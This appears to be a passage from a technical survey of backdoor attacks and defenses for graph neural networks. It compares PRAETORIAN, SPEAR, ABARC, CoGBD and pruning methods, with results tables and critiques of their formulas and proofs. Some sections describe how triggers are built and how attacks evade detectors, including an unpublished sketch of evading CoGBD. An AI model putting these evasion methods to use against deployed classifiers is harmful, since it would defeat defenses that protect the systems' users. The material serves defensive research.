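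The check in step 2 avoids needless damage to a clean graph, unlike MAD's fixed quotas. But an attacker who keeps the scores from separating would disable the whole defense. The minimum in step 4 leaves another gap, because Cora's usual ten poisoned nodes, split over three target classes, could leave every group below five. The paper argues that an attacker is unlikely to plant a backdoor with so few examples.

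PRAETORIAN lowered the average success rate of SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the four usual graphs from 85.01 to 0.55 percent. The highest remaining rate was 3.67 percent, for UGBA on Pubmed. Clean accuracy averaged 68.83 percent, compared with 69.45 percent for a model trained on an unpoisoned graph. On average, 98.5 percent of the nodes PRAETORIAN flagged as poisoned were poisoned, and it found 91.2 percent of the trigger nodes.

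Detection is slow because PRAETORIAN hides nodes one by one. Computing the scores took 43 seconds on Cora and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv, which is probably acceptable for a model trained once.

### Adaptive attacks on PRAETORIAN

The paper tests five kinds of attack that try to get around its defense, more than any of the other detector papers here.

One version of the DPGBA attack trains against a model with the same architecture as PRAETORIAN's detector, and another trains against an exact copy of the detector. PRAETORIAN lowered the first version's success rate from 72.26 to 2.96 percent and the second's from 98.09 to 0.00 percent. The second version greatly reduced clean accuracy on Cora, to 71.56 percent without the defense and 68.07 percent with it. Even a model trained on a clean graph scored only 66.15 percent when the test graph contained these triggers, so the triggers also disrupt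 predictions for nearby clean nodes.

In one attack, the attacker weakens the triggers in the training graph by randomly removing some trigger nodes and shrinking the features of the rest, then attaches full-strength triggers to the test nodes. This attack succeeded 73 to 91 percent of the time without a defense and never succeeded against PRAETORIAN. With the weakest training triggers, PRAETORIAN found only 65 percent of the poisoned nodes, but that was enough for the retraining to work.

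**Several target classes.** DPGBA's success rate fell from 90.4 to 0.0 percent and UGBA's from 96.0 to 2.2 percent.

**One trigger node and correct labels.** This attack weakens both scores. A single trigger node has no partner to correlate with. Correct labels keep the influence score low, just as they do RIGBD's score. The table shows success rates without and with PRAETORIAN, along with the share of poisoned nodes it found, all in percent. (Judging by the clean accuracy, the graph is Cora.)

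| Poisoned nodes | DPGBA, no defense | DPGBA, defended | Found | UGBA, no defense | UGBA, defended | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.74 | 18.09 | 28.0 | 92.18 | 6.76 | 84.0 |
| 20 | 70.87 | 15.83 | 33.0 | 90.31 | 4.18 | 85.0 |
| 40 | 66.96 | 0.44 | 60.5 | 93.69 | 0.44 | 97.0 |
| 80 | 61.57 | 0.00 | 81.0 | 92.98 | 0.00 | 95.0 |
| 160 | 81.22 | 0.00 | 89.9 | 93.07 | 0.27 | 97.5 |

Poisoning more nodes makes the attack easier to detect, so the attacker does best with few. The highest success rate in these tests is 18.09 percent, which the paper presents as a limit on what this kind of attack can achieve. That conclusion is too strong, because the tested attacks are simple modifications of UGBA and DPGBA. The paper doesn't test the published clean-label attacks and reports finding no public code for them.

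**Many noisy trigger nodes.** The attacker uses up to 100 of SBA's trigger nodes per target, links them all to it, and adds strong random noise to them so that none can be predicted from the others. This can defeat PRAETORIAN, but on Cora, a success rate of 80 percent required at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points. The dilemma in the paper's title is this choice between a weak attack and a conspicuous one.

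The dilemma is much milder on Pubmed, where the attacker needed about 640 poisoned nodes or 50-node triggers, but clean accuracy fell by as little as 2 points. The paper's abstract mentions only the 10-point loss. It also argues that counting links would expose such an attack. That is plausible for 50 extra neighbors on a graph where nodes average between four and five, but less clear for smaller triggers on 640 nodes, about 4 percent of the training graph.

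The noise in this attack was 30 times as large as the normal spread of the features, so an outlier filter like OD would probably remove it. SBA also doesn't learn its triggers. A harder test would be a generator trained to spread its influence over many ordinary-looking nodes, the case the theorem leaves open.

### Habits of generators and needs of attacks

SimGuard and MAD rely mostly on patterns that current trigger generators produce, and an attacker can try to train these patterns away. A backdoor can work without near-identical triggers, equal numbers of links or widely spread feature values. The model doesn't need to be extremely confident either, since a triggered node is misclassified whether the target class gets a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

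The same applies to unusual structure. *BadGCL* (2026) attacks models that continue to learn as a graph grows, and it penalizes triggers with dense or anomalous links. The paper tests the attack against defenses including A²GBD, which it describes as adaptive graph purification. According to *BadGCL*, such strong purification heavily changes the graph's links, the node features or the model's confidence, which does some harm to legitimate message passing. A²GBD reduced the attack's success much more when the structural penalty was removed. TCF's screening stage would presumably also struggle with triggers of this kind.

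PRAETORIAN's internal score falls somewhere in between. Attackers can evade it with noise or single-node triggers, but so far only by making the attack larger or weaker.

Influence is closer to a requirement, because a trigger that doesn't change a test node's prediction has failed. Clean-label attacks avoid it only during training, so a defender could still catch them by measuring influence on the test graph. TCF's verification stage would do this if it ran on that graph.

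Even at test time, the defender has to remove enough of the trigger at once to see its effect. RIGBD's random dropping can remove two or three attachment edges at once, but if there were 50, about 25 would remain after a typical round.

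## 2025 to 2026: triggers that add no edges

The defenses above are mostly designed for attacks that attach something to the target node. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a feature trigger, which changes a few numbers in the node's own features, attaches nothing, and leaves every existing edge in place.

In the toy model from the first section, a node and its three neighbors each have the value −1. If the attacker changes the node's own value to +7, the average becomes (7 − 3)/4 = 1 and the class flips. Removing a neighbor makes this worse by raising the average to (7 − 2)/3, or about 1.7.

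This attacker needs more access than the earlier ones, who could not edit the features of existing nodes. A feature trigger is realistic mainly when the attacker owns the accounts or has broken into them. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some features, such as credit records, are hard to change, so SPEAR accepts a list of features it must not change.

### How SPEAR builds its trigger

SPEAR first chooses which nodes to poison. It trains a GCN on the clean graph, groups the unlabeled nodes by predicted class, and picks those with the least certain predictions in each group. UGBA, by contrast, picks typical nodes. Ding and colleagues argue that a node with a confident prediction has features that strongly indicate its true class, which would compete with the trigger. As written, the rule also picks nodes from the target class, whose labels don't change and which probably teach the model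 little.

The attack then chooses which features to change, and it uses the same ones on every node so that the model sees a consistent pattern. The limit is 2 percent of the features or five, whichever is larger. That allows about 29 features on Cora, ten on Pubmed and five on OGB-arxiv. To pick them, SPEAR scores each feature $m$ by how much it helps the clean model:

$$\phi(m)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, m}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(r(S\cup\{m\})-r(S)\big),$$

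where $d$ is the number of features and $r(S)$ measures how well the model predicts the training labels from the features in $S$ alone. This is a Shapley value, which averages what a feature adds over all the sets it could join. Suppose there are two features, and $r$ is 0 with neither, 4 with only feature A, 2 with only feature B and 5 with both. Feature A adds 4 on its own and 3 on top of B, so it scores 3.5. Feature B scores 1.5. With 128 features there are $2^{127}$ sets to average over, so in practice the attacker has to estimate the scores from a sample.

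Finally, a small neural network computes the changes for each node. Its input $h_i$ is the surrogate GCN's encoding of the node's neighborhood, and the poisoned node gets the features

$$\tau_i = x_i + T(h_i),$$

where $T(h_i)$ is zero outside the chosen features. The generator and the surrogate take turns training, as in UGBA. The neighborhood information matters most on Cora, where replacing it with a plain network lowered the attack success rate by 22.5 percentage points. The loss was 4.5 points on Pubmed and 1.1 on OGB-arxiv.

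The limit applies to the number of changed features, not to the size of the changes. A separate loss is meant to keep the changes small:

$$-\log\big(1+\alpha\,(1-\cos(x_i,\tau_i))\big).$$

As printed, this does the opposite. With $\alpha=1$, an unchanged node contributes 0, while a node with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its original features contributes −0.41. Minimizing the loss would therefore push the generator toward larger changes. The minus sign is probably a mistake. The public code, ICT-FinD-Lab's *SPEAR*, builds on UGBA's and would show which sign the experiments used.

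### SPEAR against the existing defenses

The table gives SPEAR's success rate in percent. The last column comes from Pan and Chen, who reran RIGBD against SPEAR and added Flickr. The other columns are from the SPEAR paper.

| Graph | No defense | Prune | OD | RIGBD | RIGBD, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.85 | 97.78 | 96.31 | 91.56 | 62.28 |
| Pubmed | 95.03 | 96.70 | 92.04 | 95.33 | 89.95 |
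| Flickr | – | – | – | – | 99.99 |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.95 | 98.66 | 88.92 | 96.20 | 96.61 |

The two RIGBD figures for Cora are 29 points apart, but even the lower one means RIGBD failed. Dropping edges never removes a feature trigger, so the prediction doesn't change suddenly and RIGBD has nothing to detect.

Prune sometimes helps the attacker. In the rerun by Pan and Chen, SPEAR's success rate rose by two to three percentage points under Prune on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, although it fell by about four on Flickr. SPEAR adds no edges, but a large trigger makes the altered node look dissimilar to some of its original neighbors. Prune then cuts the edges to those neighbors, which leaves fewer of them to outweigh the node's altered features.

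OD could detect every SPEAR node in the test graph and still fail to stop the attack, because it responds by cutting the outlier's edges. This disables a trigger node, but a feature trigger remains in the isolated node, and the model then classifies that node from its altered features alone.

Ding and colleagues also report that SPEAR achieves success rates above 89 percent on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv with only 0.05 percent of the training nodes poisoned, which is about eight nodes on Pubmed. In another test on OGB-arxiv, the attack remained highly effective when it could change only one of the 128 features.

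### Deleting honest edges

If a feature trigger gets stronger when the node loses neighbors, an attacker can remove some of them directly. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, proposed this in March 2025. Their attack, ABARC, covers both whole-graph and node classification. For a node, it works as follows:

1. Use GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates which inputs a prediction depends on, to find the 30 percent of features that matter most for that node.
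2. Set all of them to one shared value, as high as three constraints allow. The changed node must have a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original, the value must lie within the range of real values, and it must be of the right type (a yes-or-no feature can't become 0.67).
3. Delete the node's edges to neighbors whose similarity to it is below 0.5.

(The prose says that the attack deletes edges *above* the threshold, but the equation, the algorithm and the worked example all delete the ones below it.)

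In that example, a paper uses two of the three most important words, and the attack adds the third. Its new features have a similarity of 0.82 to the old ones. The changed paper's similarities to its four neighbors are 0, 0.67, 0.82 and 0, so the attack deletes two of the four edges.

The attacker must control the node's links as well as its features. This is plausible on a social network, because someone who can edit a profile can usually also unfollow other accounts.

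On Cora, Citeseer and Flickr, ABARC succeeded at least 95.85 percent of the time with GCN, GAT and GraphSage, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.85 points. An earlier attack that used a feature trigger but deleted no edges, which Dong and colleagues call EXP, succeeded between 40 and 84 percent of the time. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to edge deletion alone. In a separate test, ABARC's success rate rose with the deletion threshold, which is more direct evidence that removing neighbors helps.

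The reported settings are hard to reconcile on Cora. Thirty percent of the features is about 430 words. Setting all of them to 1 can keep the similarity above 0.5 only for a Cora paper that already used at least 108 of the listed words, and Cora's papers use about 18 on average. The attack must have changed fewer features or relaxed a constraint.

Dong and colleagues tested ABARC against only two defenses. It succeeded more than 99 percent of the time against a form of randomized smoothing that drops edges and sets 40 percent of each node's features to zero. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that sends every input to one class, detected nothing unusual. They did not test Prune, OD or RIGBD. Prune would probably help little, since the attacker has already deleted the dissimilar edges.

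### Comparing a node with its neighborhood

Pan and Chen looked for a sign that subgraph triggers and feature triggers have in common. They define the feature-based homophily of a node $v$ as

$$\mathcal{H}(v)=\mathrm{sim}(x_v, m_v),$$

where $x_v$ holds the node's features, $m_v$ is the average of its neighbors' features, and sim is usually cosine similarity. A feature trigger changes $x_v$ and a subgraph trigger changes $m_v$, so either could lower the similarity between them. The table repeats the clean averages given earlier beside those of GTA's and UGBA's trigger nodes, and adds the averages for each attack's poisoned nodes.

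| Graph | Clean | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.177 | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.142 | 0.121 |
| Pubmed | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.194 | 0.178 | 0.089 |
| Flickr | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.310 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.835 | 0.585 | 0.710 | 0.525 | 0.085 |

The poisoned average is lower in all sixteen cases, but by very different amounts. On Flickr, SPEAR's poisoned nodes average 0.3098 and clean nodes 0.3201. Pan and Chen describe the gap as substantial throughout, but it is not substantial in this case. They don't report how widely individual nodes vary, so we can't tell from the averages how well a cut-off would separate the two groups.

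On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's similarity falls from 0.814, the clean average in that run, to 0.085. If the poisoned nodes started near the clean average and the trigger is at right angles to the other features, the trigger must be more than nine times as long as the node's original feature vector. A smaller trigger could have this effect only by pointing away from the neighborhood's features, which is difficult when only five of the 128 features can change. SPEAR was therefore probably conspicuous in this run. That would fit the sign of its similarity loss as printed, though the Flickr result shows no evidence of the same problem.

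### What the proof assumes

Pan and Chen also present a theorem that any effective graph backdoor attack gives backdoored nodes a lower expected homophily than clean nodes. The proof uses a simplified GNN without nonlinearities and measures similarity with the inner product $\langle x_v, m_v\rangle$, although their measurements use cosine similarity. The inner product also depends on the length of the vectors, so doubling a node's features doubles it without changing the cosine.

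A feature trigger $\Delta x_v$ does not change the neighborhood average $m_v$, so it changes the similarity by $\langle \Delta x_v, m_v\rangle$ and lowers it only if this amount is negative. The proof splits the trigger into a part that pushes the prediction toward the target class and a remainder. It assumes that the pushing direction is on average opposed to the neighborhood's features, and that the remainder does not on average increase the similarity. The justification for the second assumption is that an attacker who cares only about success has no reason to make the remainder increase the similarity. An attacker who wants to evade this defense does have a reason to do so.

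The assumption about the pushing direction is also doubtful for SPEAR, which prioritizes nodes with uncertain predictions. Some of these nodes will have neighbors from the target class, and pushing them toward that class could make them *more* like their neighbors.

For subgraph triggers, the proof assumes its own conclusion, which is that the attack lowers the average similarity between $x_v$ and $m_v$ by some positive amount.

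Another assumption, that the average homophily of clean nodes is at least that of the whole graph, nearly implies the theorem. If every node is either clean or backdoored, the overall average lies between the averages of the two groups, so the backdoored average can't be above the clean one. It remains only to prove that the two averages aren't equal.

Even a real drop in homophily would not prove the theorem, because the proof compares poisoned nodes with themselves before the attack, while the theorem compares them with other nodes. For example, an attacker on Cora could poison nodes with a homophily of 0.5. If the trigger lowers it to 0.4, it is still more than twice the clean average.

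ABARC falls outside the proof, which covers only attacks that change either features or edges, but not both. Its edge deletion also directly offsets the drop in homophily that the trigger causes. In the example above, suppose that both similar neighbors use the paper's two original words, one of them uses one further word, and the two unrelated neighbors use two other words each. The paper's cosine similarity to its averaged neighborhood is 0.78 before the attack. Adding the third word lowers it to 0.64, and deleting the edges to the two unrelated neighbors raises it to 0.77, which reverses almost the entire drop even though the trigger is still there.

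The theorem is therefore better read as describing attacks that do not try to match the neighborhood. The table supports this reading for GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR, though only weakly on Flickr.

### How CoGBD finds and handles suspicious nodes

The defense that Pan and Chen built on this idea, Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense (CoGBD), doesn't use the cosine similarity directly. It trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph to produce two things for each node: a reconstruction $\bar x_i$ of the node's features and a reconstruction $\bar m_i$ of its neighborhood. The node's error is

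$$e_i=\lVert x_i-\bar x_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m_i-\bar m_i\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x_i-\bar m_i\rVert^2.$$

The last term compares the node with its reconstructed neighborhood and represents homophily. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third terms.

The toy model shows what each term contributes. Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs −1 for everything, and $\alpha=\beta=1$. A clean node has an error of 0. The node with its own value changed to +7 has an error of 64 in both the first and third terms. A node that keeps its −1 but has a trigger node at +9 attached to it has a neighborhood average of 1.5, which gives an error of 6.25 in the second term only. The trigger node itself has an error of 200. Squared distances grow with the length of a vector, so CoGBD is partly an outlier test like OD. Unlike OD, it doesn't rebuild the whole table of links, so the computation it needs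 grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

(The formula for the target matrix defines $m_i$ as the *sum* of the neighbors' features, while the cost analysis mentions averaging. A sum would give well-connected nodes large errors even if they perfectly matched their neighbors, so the experiments presumably used the average.)

CoGBD then does the following:

1. Flag the 3 percent of nodes with the largest errors.
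2. Treat flagged nodes without labels as trigger nodes and cut their edges.
3. Treat flagged nodes with labels as poisoned nodes, and keep them in the graph.
4. Train a new model that learns the ordinary labels but lowers its confidence in the labels of the suspected poisoned nodes, as RIGBD's retraining does for its flagged nodes.

The last step weights each node by a suspicion score, so that a wrongly flagged node does less damage. With $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ for the mean and standard deviation of the errors, $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ for a setting that controls how sharply the score changes, the printed score is

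$$s_i=\sigma\left(-\frac{e_i-\mu_e}{\tau\,\sigma_e}\right).$$

The weight of a suspected poisoned node is proportional to a power of $s_i$, and the weight of an ordinary training label is proportional to a power of $1-s_i$. Pan and Chen explain that a larger $s_i$ means a stronger deviation, but the minus sign in the formula makes the score fall as the error rises. With $\tau=0.5$, a node two standard deviations above the mean gets a score of 0.02, but by their explanation it should get 0.98. Used as written, the formula would nearly ignore the most suspicious nodes during suppression and give full weight to false labels on any unusual nodes that the detector missed. The experiments almost certainly used the opposite sign, but the May 2026 version of the paper doesn't link to code that would confirm this.

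### CoGBD's results

The table gives the success rate of each attack under CoGBD in percent. Without a defense, the rates were between 92.72 and 100 percent.

| Graph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pubmed | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.00 | 7.27 |
| Flickr | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.00 | 2.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

This is far better than RIGBD's results against SPEAR. But differences of two or three points mean little. The paper reports success rates of 2.88, 2.03, 0.98 and 0.09 percent in different places for UGBA on OGB-arxiv, all with the same number of poisoned nodes, trigger size and 3 percent share.

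The zero rates on Cora may have the same hidden drawback as RIGBD's near-zero rates on Pubmed, because SimGuard's results suggest that even a clean model would assign about 6 percent of Cora's test nodes to the target class.

CoGBD also worked with GAT and GraphSage as the final model, with attack success rates of at most 7.49 percent. But the GAT results on Flickr are poor evidence that the defense works. Clean accuracy there is 40.35 percent after each of the four attacks, and Dong and colleagues list one class that accounts for 42 percent of Flickr's training labels. A model that assigned every node to that class would have about this accuracy, and its attack success rate would be zero unless that class was the target.

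Pan and Chen removed the parts of CoGBD one at a time on OGB-arxiv. The table gives the resulting success rates in percent.

| Version | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoGBD | 0.00 | 2.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| No feature error | 0.00 | 55.66 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| No neighborhood error | 0.06 | 42.74 | 78.46 | 0.72 |
| No homophily error | 23.00 | 54.16 | 79.31 | 0.00 |
| No suspicion weights | 0.17 | 2.23 | 4.38 | 0.28 |

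UGBA gets past the defense if any one of the three errors is left out, so a defender needs all three. The suspicion weights hardly affect attack success rates and mainly protect clean accuracy.

SPEAR, the attack that motivated CoGBD, is the easiest to stop. It still fails when the homophily error is removed from CoGBD, and almost completely fails when either of the other two errors is removed. This is expected if SPEAR's triggers on OGB-arxiv are as large as the similarity figures suggest, because a huge feature value increases several errors at once. Running this test on Flickr would have been more informative. CoGBD reportedly found every SPEAR node there even though their average homophily was nearly normal, so some other property must have exposed them. The triggers may have been long feature vectors that point in roughly the same direction as the neighborhood's features, which would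 barely change the cosine similarity but produce large squared errors.

CoGBD's reported detection rates are too high for its default of flagging 3 percent of nodes. Cora's training graph has about 2,170 nodes, and 40 three-node triggers add 120 more. Three percent is about 69 nodes, so CoGBD could flag fewer than half of the 40 poisoned nodes and 120 trigger nodes. For UGBA, the paper reports finding 80 percent of the poisoned nodes and 71 percent of the trigger nodes, or about 117 in total. The rates for GTA and DPGBA are also too high on both Cora and Pubmed. Pan and Chen probably flagged a larger share of nodes on these graphs, or measured the detection rates differently from how they describe them.

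On OGB-arxiv, by contrast, the quota flags too many nodes. SPEAR poisons 565 nodes and adds no trigger nodes, but a quota of 3 percent of the training graph flags about 4,060, so at least 86 percent of the flagged nodes are clean. Pan and Chen acknowledge that precision can be low and rely on the weights to limit the harm. Flagging too many nodes can also weaken the defense itself. With a quota of 10 percent, GTA succeeded 24.37 percent of the time, even though CoGBD had found every poisoned node and every trigger node.

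A share of 1 percent was enough on OGB-arxiv, and the results there show that CoGBD stops different attacks in different ways. At that setting, it found none of UGBA's poisoned nodes and only 3 percent of GTA's, but it found all of their trigger nodes and both attacks failed completely, so cutting edges must have been enough. Cutting edges does nothing useful against SPEAR, so the defense depends entirely on finding poisoned nodes and retraining. CoGBD found all of SPEAR's poisoned nodes at the 1 percent setting. In a separate test with 1,017 poisoned nodes, it found 77 percent of them, and SPEAR succeeded 3.90 percent of the time.

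Pan and Chen did not test CoGBD against ABARC or any attack designed to evade it. SPEAR would be easy to adapt for this purpose, since its generator already receives an encoding of each node's neighborhood. An attacker could penalize the distance between the altered features and the neighborhood average, and choose training nodes that match their neighbors unusually well. The penalty would probably weaken the trigger, but no one has published a measurement of how much.

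## What purification costs in clean accuracy

Prune deletes mostly clean edges, even when the attacker poisons many nodes. On the full OGB-arxiv graph, Prune's 10 percent quota is about 116,600 edges, while 565 triggers with at most four edges each add at most 2,260. Even if Prune deleted all of those, about 98 percent of the edges it deleted would be clean.

The training graph is smaller. It keeps 80 percent of the nodes, and an edge survives only if both of its ends do, which leaves about 64 percent of the edges. With $E$ honest edges, $P$ poisoned nodes and a share $c$ of all edges deleted, the malicious share of the deleted edges is at most

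$$\frac{4P}{c\,(E+4P)}.$$

The table applies this to the numbers of poisoned nodes that Zhang and colleagues used, with $c=0.1$.

| Graph | Honest edges | Trigger edges, at most | Deleted | Honest share of deleted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3,475 | 160 | 360 | 56% |
| Pubmed | 28,400 | 640 | 2,900 | 78% |
| Flickr | 575,800 | 640 | 57,600 | 99% |
| OGB-arxiv | 746,400 | 2,260 | 74,900 | 97% |

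On OGB-arxiv, half of the deleted edges would be malicious only if the defender deleted just 0.6 percent of all edges and the trigger edges connected the least similar pairs of nodes in the graph. If the trigger nodes resemble their targets, as UGBA's do, nearly all the edges Prune deletes are legitimate.

Deleting a clean edge doesn't always lower accuracy, because many edges between the least similar papers connect different research areas. The loss also depends on how much information the edges add to the node features. Jin and colleagues found that a model with no edges scored about 21 points below an unattacked GCN on Cora but only 3 points below it on Pubmed.

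### Pruning with and without a backdoor

Dai and colleagues ran Prune and Prune+LD on both unattacked and attacked graphs. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, averaged over three architectures. The last three columns are also averaged over four attacks (two forms of SBA, plus GTA and UGBA).

| Graph | Unattacked, no defense | Unattacked, Prune | Unattacked, Prune+LD | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, Prune | Attacked, Prune+LD |
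|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.09 | 79.68 | 79.68 | 83.92 | 82.97 | 80.08 |
| Pubmed | 84.86 | 85.09 | 85.12 | 85.00 | 84.98 | 83.96 |
| Flickr | 46.40 | 43.02 | 43.02 | 46.55 | 43.37 | 44.37 |
| OGB-arxiv | 65.50 | 62.16 | 62.16 | 65.15 | 63.63 | 63.88 |

Prune lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 to 3.4 points on three of the four unattacked graphs and does not lower it on Pubmed. On Cora, however, accuracy is about 83 percent after pruning the attacked graph, more than three points higher than after pruning the unattacked one. This is strange because false labels shouldn't make a model better at classifying clean nodes. The paper doesn't comment on the difference.

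Deleting trigger edges uses up part of the deletion quota and so spares some legitimate edges, but this effect is too small to be the reason, since ten triggers account for at most 40 of the roughly 350 deleted edges. It also can't explain why UGBA's pruned graph still gives 82.66 percent accuracy, because most of UGBA's triggers survive pruning.

A mistake in the table is more likely. On unattacked Cora, Prune and Prune+LD have identical accuracy, and the detailed results also match for each architecture. Discarding labels should change the accuracy, and on attacked Cora it lowers it by a further three points or so. The repeated figure of 79.68 is close to the attacked result for Prune+LD, so it probably belongs to that method. If so, plain Prune lowers accuracy on Cora by only about one point, and most of the loss comes from discarding labels on a graph with fewer than 300 of them.

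Later experiments by Pan and colleagues support this reading. Plain Prune lowered their GCN's accuracy on attacked Cora by 0.2 to 2.2 points, averaging 1.1 over four attacks.

The same mistake wouldn't explain OGB-arxiv, where the unattacked figure is about 1.5 points below the attacked one for both methods. The two sets of runs may have used slightly different cut-offs or settings. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, Prune's effect on this graph ranged from a gain of 1.0 point to a loss of 1.7. A loss of one to three points is about as precise an estimate as these figures allow. Dai and colleagues call the effect on OGB-arxiv negligible, which understates the 3.3-point loss in their own results on the unattacked graph.

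On Flickr, pruning lowers accuracy from 46.40 to 43.02 percent. A model that always predicted the largest class would score around 42 percent, so pruning removes about three quarters of the model's advantage over that baseline.

### Down-weighting, voting and retraining

GNNGuard lowers the weight of suspicious edges, and randomized smoothing takes a vote over copies of the graph with edges missing. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, both usually lowered clean accuracy more than OD or RIGBD did, though they may sound gentler than permanent deletion. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, averaged over GTA, UGBA and DPGBA.

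| Graph | No defense | GNNGuard | Smoothing | OD | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1 | 78.4 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Citeseer | 74.2 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 73.9 |
| Pubmed | 85.0 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| Physics | 93.6 | 85.0 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 95.5 |
| Flickr | 43.6 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| OGB-arxiv | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 65.7 |

(The undefended average for Physics is low because of one result, 89.30 percent under GTA. The other two are above 95.)

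Smoothing lowers clean accuracy by 12 points on Cora and hardly at all on Pubmed, which fits with accuracy depending more on edges in Cora than in Pubmed. Dropping more edges makes this clearer. When Zhang and colleagues raised the drop rate to 80 percent, accuracy fell to about 66 percent on Cora and 55 percent on OGB-arxiv, but stayed above 85 percent on Pubmed. Even at that rate, the attacks on Cora succeeded more than a third of the time.

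RIGBD avoids this cost because it restores all the edges before the final training.

The reported drop in clean accuracy from GNNGuard on Cora seems reliable, because Pan and colleagues measured nearly the same drop, 4.7 points. The two papers disagree on OGB-arxiv, where Zhang and colleagues report a loss of about two points and Pan and colleagues' figures show a gain of about half a point.

RIGBD appears to improve accuracy on several graphs, partly because it is compared with a model trained on false labels, which lower clean accuracy when there are enough of them. In a test with DPGBA on Cora, the undefended model's accuracy fell from 84.81 percent with 10 poisoned nodes to 80.00 percent with 160, while RIGBD's fell only from 85.56 to 84.07 percent. Most of RIGBD's four-point advantage with 160 poisoned nodes comes from repairing damage done by the attack.

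A defense's loss of clean accuracy is better measured against an ordinary model on an unpoisoned graph. Zhang and colleagues also made this comparison, and RIGBD's losses ranged from 0.08 points on Pubmed to 0.60 on OGB-arxiv. Among the later detectors, PRAETORIAN lost an average of about 0.6 points by this measure. MAD lost at most 1.5 points.

### Honest nodes in the retraining step

Methods that retrain against the target class can reduce accuracy on clean nodes even without deleting anything. When the detector wrongly flags a clean node, retraining trains the model to avoid that node's correct label. CoGBD's fixed quota makes these false positives common.

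On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR poisons 565 nodes, and CoGBD's quota also includes around 3,500 clean ones. Only nodes with training labels enter the retraining step, and roughly one node in eight to ten has a label. If the wrongly flagged nodes are labeled at the same rate, CoGBD suppresses about 350 to 440 correct labels along with the 565 false ones.

CoGBD limits the loss of clean accuracy by weighting each node by its reconstruction error. Pan and colleagues measured clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv with and without these weights. An ordinary model trained on the unpoisoned graph scored 65.17 percent.

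| Attack | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 65.08 | 60.51 |
| UGBA | 65.42 | 63.64 |
| DPGBA | 65.98 | 63.37 |
| SPEAR | 67.23 | 63.92 |

The weights preserve between 1.8 and 4.6 points of clean accuracy. Without them, CoGBD would reduce clean accuracy on this graph more than OD or RIGBD did in the tests above.

Clean accuracy also depends on how strongly the defender suppresses the flagged labels. CoGBD multiplies the suppression term by λ. When Pan and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1, both attack success and clean accuracy fell. They recommend setting λ to 0.1 in most cases.

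Strong suppression is risky because a wrongly flagged node can affect training much more than a clean node that the model has learned well. Let $p$ be the model's probability for a node's recorded label and $z$ the score the model gives that label before converting scores to probabilities. Ignoring node weights, ordinary training raises $z$ with a gradient of size $1-p$, and suppression lowers it with a gradient of size $\lambda(1-p)$. An unflagged clean node with $p=0.99$ therefore contributes a gradient of only 0.01, while a wrongly flagged node that training has already pushed down to $p=0.01$ still contributes $0.99\lambda$.

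At λ = 1, that one mistake initially outweighs nearly a hundred similar nodes with correct labels. At λ = 0.1, it outweighs about ten. The correctly labeled nodes gain influence on training as the model's predicted probabilities for their labels fall, so the model continues to fit them, but it may settle at a lower confidence in the correct class.

RIGBD uses the equivalent of λ = 1 and still loses little accuracy because more than 90 percent of the nodes it flagged on OGB-arxiv were poisoned. A detector with many false alarms needs either weaker suppression or a way to give less weight to the nodes it flags with low confidence.

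### Prompt learning and continual learning

Pruning can reduce clean accuracy far more in graph prompt learning than in an ordinary GCN trained from scratch. In graph prompt learning, a developer freezes the weights of a pre-trained GNN and learns a small addition to the input that adapts it to a new task. In a test against a backdoor attack on this kind of system, pruning lowered clean accuracy on Pubmed from 71.4 to 62.4 percent, and the attack's success rate remained high.

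The nine-point loss is striking because pruning did not lower an ordinary GNN's accuracy on the same graph. A plausible reason is that the fixed model relies on neighborhoods resembling those in its pre-training data, and the small learned addition can't compensate when pruning removes many edges. A GNN trained on the pruned graph can adjust all of its weights.

Continual learning is another difficult setting. *BadGCL* studies models trained to learn a sequence of tasks, each with its own data and classes, while retaining what they learned earlier. The attacker can poison only the first task, so the backdoor has to survive all the later training. A²GBD, the strong purification method the paper tests, somewhat harms legitimate message passing.

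A filter with a fixed quota would be especially wasteful here. One of the paper's benchmarks, CoraFull, has 35 tasks. If the tasks were equal in size and a defender cleaned all of them because they didn't know when the attack happened, about 97 percent of the deletions would fall in tasks the attacker never touched.

When a model learns tasks in sequence, filtering mistakes may also last longer than in a single training run. If a filter removes much of a small class in an early task, later tasks may not include any more examples of it. In the harder of the two settings *BadGCL* tests, the model must choose among all the classes seen so far, so it has to distinguish a weakly learned early class from a growing number of others.

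### Graphs whose honest links join dissimilar nodes

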